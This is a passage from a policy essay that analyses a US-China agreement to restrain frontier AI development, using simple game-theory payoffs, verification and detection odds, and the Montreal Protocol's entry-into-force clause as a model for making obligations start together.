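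An open release by a country outside the agreement would reach everyone inside it. The parties might then have to defend themselves against a capability that their own developers had agreed not to publish. This is a strong reason for the parties to share defensive tools and to let restrictions lapse where they no longer prevent anything. A rule for letting restrictions lapse would need to require strict proof that the outside model was as dangerous as the restricted ones, or parties could easily use it to escape their commitments.

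Countries outside the agreement matter less at first than later. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. A bilateral agreement could therefore give the two governments useful time, but they would have to use some of it to bring other countries in.

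The members would have considerable leverage over outsiders. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified oversight of frontier AI should be able to import the most advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising incentives. Both approaches depend on the members controlling something that outsiders need, so they will weaken as other countries learn to make good chips or as training needs fewer of them. Many governments would also resent having to accept rules from Washington and Beijing to buy advanced chips.

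### When restraint pays

Even a clear and verifiable obligation holds only if each state does better by keeping it. A simple game with two states shows when that is the case. The numbers are illustrative and give the value of each outcome to the state choosing its policy.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Here both states want the agreement, but neither wants to be the only one keeping it. Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. A government that sees a 60 percent chance of its rival holding back will race, even though it would prefer that both held back.

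In this game, neither state gains from cheating on a partner that keeps its word, so verification only has to reassure each state that the other is restraining itself. A trigger that the rival can't observe makes this much harder, because it lowers *p* even when both governments are honest.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint however trustworthy the rival is. Cheating must therefore carry an expected penalty of at least 1, so that racing alone is worth no more than the 4 from mutual restraint. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

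A penalty of 1 is the bare minimum, because it makes restraint as good as racing only if the other state is certain to restrain. An expected penalty of 2 lowers the value of racing alone to 3. This brings back the first game, in which the probability that the other state restrains must be above 2/3. Governments therefore need both punishment and reassurance if the prize for winning is large.

The most believable punishment is for the other state to resume its own development. If it does so in time, the cheating state gets 2, the value of a race, instead of 5, a loss of 3. A one-in-three chance of being caught in time therefore makes the expected loss 1, which is the minimum penalty. In Gan's model, which uses different payoffs, a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to deter it at the start of a pause.

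This is more encouraging than the usual demand for near-perfect inspection, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that thought defeat would be fatal might want much better odds. The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause, from 12 months at the start of Gan's example to less than six after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow by then.

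Very fast verification could make states less tempted to leave an agreement suddenly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that could enforce rules by themselves, notes that an agreement based only on verification becomes unstable if states fear that others will suddenly break out of it. But if each side could see a violation almost immediately, a state that cheated would have to win within hours. Few plausible projects could do that today, although the chance might grow as AI speeds up its own research.

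Which of the two games is more realistic depends partly on how governments see the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed model in which racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find that a ban would serve each state's interests under some conditions. This is perhaps unsurprising, since two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the conditions are reasonable. Mutual restraint becomes stable if governments think losing control would be bad enough, while both race if they fear a rival's victory more.

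They find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. This suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would be under particular strain now, since their developers are perhaps only months apart. When the gap is large, the leader may pause while the weaker state keeps racing, hoping to overtake. Restraint is generally easier when the winner gains less. This supports sharing the benefits of AI, since a state that expects to get useful models anyway has less to fear from coming second.

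### Making the obligations start together

The Montreal Protocol dealt with one part of this problem, the fear of going first. Under the terms agreed in 1987, it would take effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it, and those states had to account for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Until then, a state that ratified early had no obligations under the protocol, so it could show that it was willing to act without exposing its industry to competitors in states that had not agreed. Enough states ratified for the protocol to take effect on the planned date, 1 January 1989.

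In the first game, such a clause removes the outcome worth 0 from the decision to join. A state that ratifies gets the agreement if enough others do the same, and otherwise keeps the freedom to race, so it doesn't need to be two-thirds sure that others will join before it signs. The clause can't stop a party from cheating later, which is why the Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with states outside it. An outsider could avoid those restrictions if the parties found that it was complying with the limits. A similar exemption might suit Taiwan in an agreement on AI.

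Suppose an AI treaty took effect once it was ratified by eleven countries that together had two thirds of the world's most advanced computing power. The United States probably has more than that share by itself, so it and ten small countries might bring the treaty into force without China. The treaty would therefore have to name the United States and China as countries that must ratify it. It could also require only notification at first, and delay the more demanding obligations until inspectors had counted each side's chips. Each government would then learn whether the other reported honestly before either had to stop a training run.
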